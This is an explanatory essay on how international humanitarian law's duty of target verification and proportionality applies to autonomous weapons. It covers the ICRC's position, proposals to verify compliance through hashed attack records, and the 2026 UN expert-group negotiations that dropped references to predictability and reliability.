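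In NATO's procedure for planned attacks, analysts find a possible target and collect what they know about it in a folder. Others check the quality of the intelligence, and legal advisers help determine whether an attack would be lawful. This work may happen weeks before the attack, and it covers only the target as described in the folder. Just before the strike, somebody has to match that description to a real building or vehicle, a step called positive identification.

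Circumstances can change in the meantime. The British manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that is no longer a military objective once the unit has moved elsewhere. Norway's manual requires attackers to identify a person again if they lose sight of him.

When a commander sends out a weapon to search for rocket launchers, there is no particular launcher to identify yet. Sari concludes that the commander cannot complete target verification when he activates the weapon. Part of the work remains, and the weapon does it. How much depends on the design, as his two examples show:

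| Element | Weapon modelled on the Harpy | Weapon modelled on the SPICE-250 |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People supply the radar signatures, and the weapon senses emissions | People supply the target profiles, and the weapon searches with a camera |
| Assessing reliability | People set the required match, and the weapon applies it | People set the required match, and the weapon applies it to learned features |
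| Legal category | People decide before launch | People decide before launch |
| Individuation | The weapon confirms the radar and strikes at once | The weapon picks an object and tracks it until the strike |

In both cases, people decide in advance which types of object are lawful targets, but the image-matching weapon then has more to do. It may find several suitable objects and rank them, and it has to keep track of the one it picks, because a self-propelled gun could drive behind a barn and a tractor could come out on the other side. (In standard use, the real SPICE-250 attacks a target that the crew has assigned, so this example goes further than the product.) If the weapon also adjusted its own target profiles, it would start to change the legal categories that people had set, and Sari thinks it would become harder to distinguish applying a legal decision from making one.

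### The Red Cross's objection

The ICRC holds that only people may judge whether an attack is lawful, and that they can't leave any of this judgement to the machine. It says commanders don't know what an autonomous weapon will strike, so before activating it they must assess every strike it could make, anywhere in its area of operation and at any time while it operates. They must also allow for changes they could reasonably foresee.

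Suppose a commander wants a weapon to search a valley for self-propelled guns for six hours. The ICRC holds that the commander must be satisfied before launch that anything the weapon might strike in that time will be a lawful target, so the commander cannot launch if a farmer might drive a harvester through the valley and the weapon might mistake it for a gun. Sari holds that the commander decides beforehand that guns of this type are lawful targets, but that the check on any particular gun is not complete until the weapon has classified it.

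The ICRC and Sari both hold people responsible for the attack, and both want current information. As Sari notes, the ICRC says that instructions given in advance are not sufficient precautions on their own. The two differ on whether a careful forecast can count as verification. Sari seems to have the better reading of the treaty's wording, since a forecast about a whole valley does not identify any one object in it. When such a forecast is possible, the ICRC's approach protects civilians better because it doesn't depend on the machine to detect a civilian object such as a harvester.

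On Sari's reading, the legal check also depends on the technical one. The treaty places the duty on people, but they carry out the last part of it through the autonomous weapon, so they need to know how often it is wrong and how many other objects are nearby. Where real targets are rare, most of the objects that even an accurate weapon flags may not be targets. A commander who relied on the weapon alone in that situation, despite having a working video link and an operator free to look, would hardly have done everything feasible.

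Other duties, including proportionality, have the same timing. A rocket launcher alone in a field and one beside a clinic are the same type of target, but only an attack on the second would put patients at risk, and nobody can weigh that risk until the weapon has found a specific launcher. Sari sees three ways to handle this. The weapon could send its data to a person, which slows the attack. It could judge proportionality itself, which he thinks current AI cannot do. Or it could break off the attack whenever it detects a possible danger to civilians, which would make it much less useful. Breaking off is the easiest to program, but the weapon would still have to recognise a clinic.

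### Predictability and due care

In their 2022 paper, *Predictability, Distinction & Due Care in the use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the philosophers Alexander Blanchard and Mariarosaria Taddeo argue that distinction both forbids aiming at civilians and requires due care, a real effort to avoid harming them. In their view, a commander who cannot predict what a weapon will do is in a poor position to make that effort.

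A commander who knows an autonomous weapon's error rate does not need to predict which vehicle it will misidentify. The commander can shorten the mission or clear a road, and estimate how much each measure helps. Without knowing the error rate, the commander can take the same measures but cannot tell whether they are enough.

A commander has only the test report to predict how a newly arrived autonomous weapon will behave. Commanders have never been able to predict exactly what soldiers will do either, but after working with a platoon for a year, they usually know who panics and who is careful.

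### Why outside inspectors would struggle

Each state runs all of these checks on its own weapons. If states agreed to limit autonomous weapons, they would also want to know whether other states were complying. Inspectors can count missile launchers because they are large and hard to hide, but autonomy lies in software, which an army could change after the inspectors left. The army would also hesitate to let inspectors read the program, since that might help an enemy fool the weapon.

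The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann discussed this in 2013 in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a working paper for ICRAC, the campaign group. They proposed that armies keep evidence that a person had controlled each attack. It would work roughly like this:

1. During an attack, the army records the sensor images, the operator's commands and the times.
2. A computer turns the record into a hash, a short string of characters. Changing a single pixel in the record would produce a completely different hash.
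3. The army keeps the record secret but sends the hash to the inspectors.
4. If the inspectors later question the attack, the army shows them the record. They calculate its hash again and compare it with the one they received.

If the two match, nobody has altered the record since the army sent the hash. The army might have falsified it before then, or failed to report some attacks. But faking consistent records for thousands of attacks would be hard, particularly if inspectors could compare some of the records with wreckage and witness accounts.

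The records would show whether a person had chosen the target, but not how well the weapon recognises targets. Inspectors would need to know that if a treaty allowed autonomous weapons that met some standard of reliability. Hashes could help a little here too, because if a state gave inspectors the hash of the software it had tested, they could check whether a captured drone was running that version. They would still have to trust the state's test results or run their own tests.

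### What states agreed in 2026

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the UN expert group's draft from last December, covered legal reviews, modified systems and testing. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots responded to that part of the draft in *Box IV* (2026), asking states to make the measures legal obligations. The group also argued that nobody can understand a weapon's effects unless the weapon is predictable and reliable, and it was wary of relying on simulated tests.

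On 3 September, a day before the talks ended, the chair presented a revised draft with a change to the paragraph on understanding these weapons. He said it is difficult to ensure that somebody understands a system, so the text would ask that the system *can* be understood (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, automatic transcript). Switzerland called the draft a minimum and warned against diluting it further.

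The group weakened it the next day. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, or design and development. The organisation blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for weakening the text. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries agreed to it.

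In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript, the chair says that the measures to reduce risk still rest on a requirement that people can understand how such a weapon is used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. That understanding is useful, but it is different from knowing how reliable the weapon is. A commander may understand that a weapon compares shapes with stored pictures of tanks without knowing how often it mistakes a harvester for one. An army might also know a weapon's error rate from long testing even though nobody can explain how its network reaches a particular answer.

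States also disagree about how much the text changes. Türkiye's delegate said the text's references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant human control, according to a United Nations transcript. Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting that each state should decide what form human control takes.

Before the review conference in November, Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other organisations asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The conference instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument. Anews reports that the group may also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. The experts have until 2028 to decide whether to bring back the references to reliability and predictability. The group works by consensus, so any country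 can block their return.
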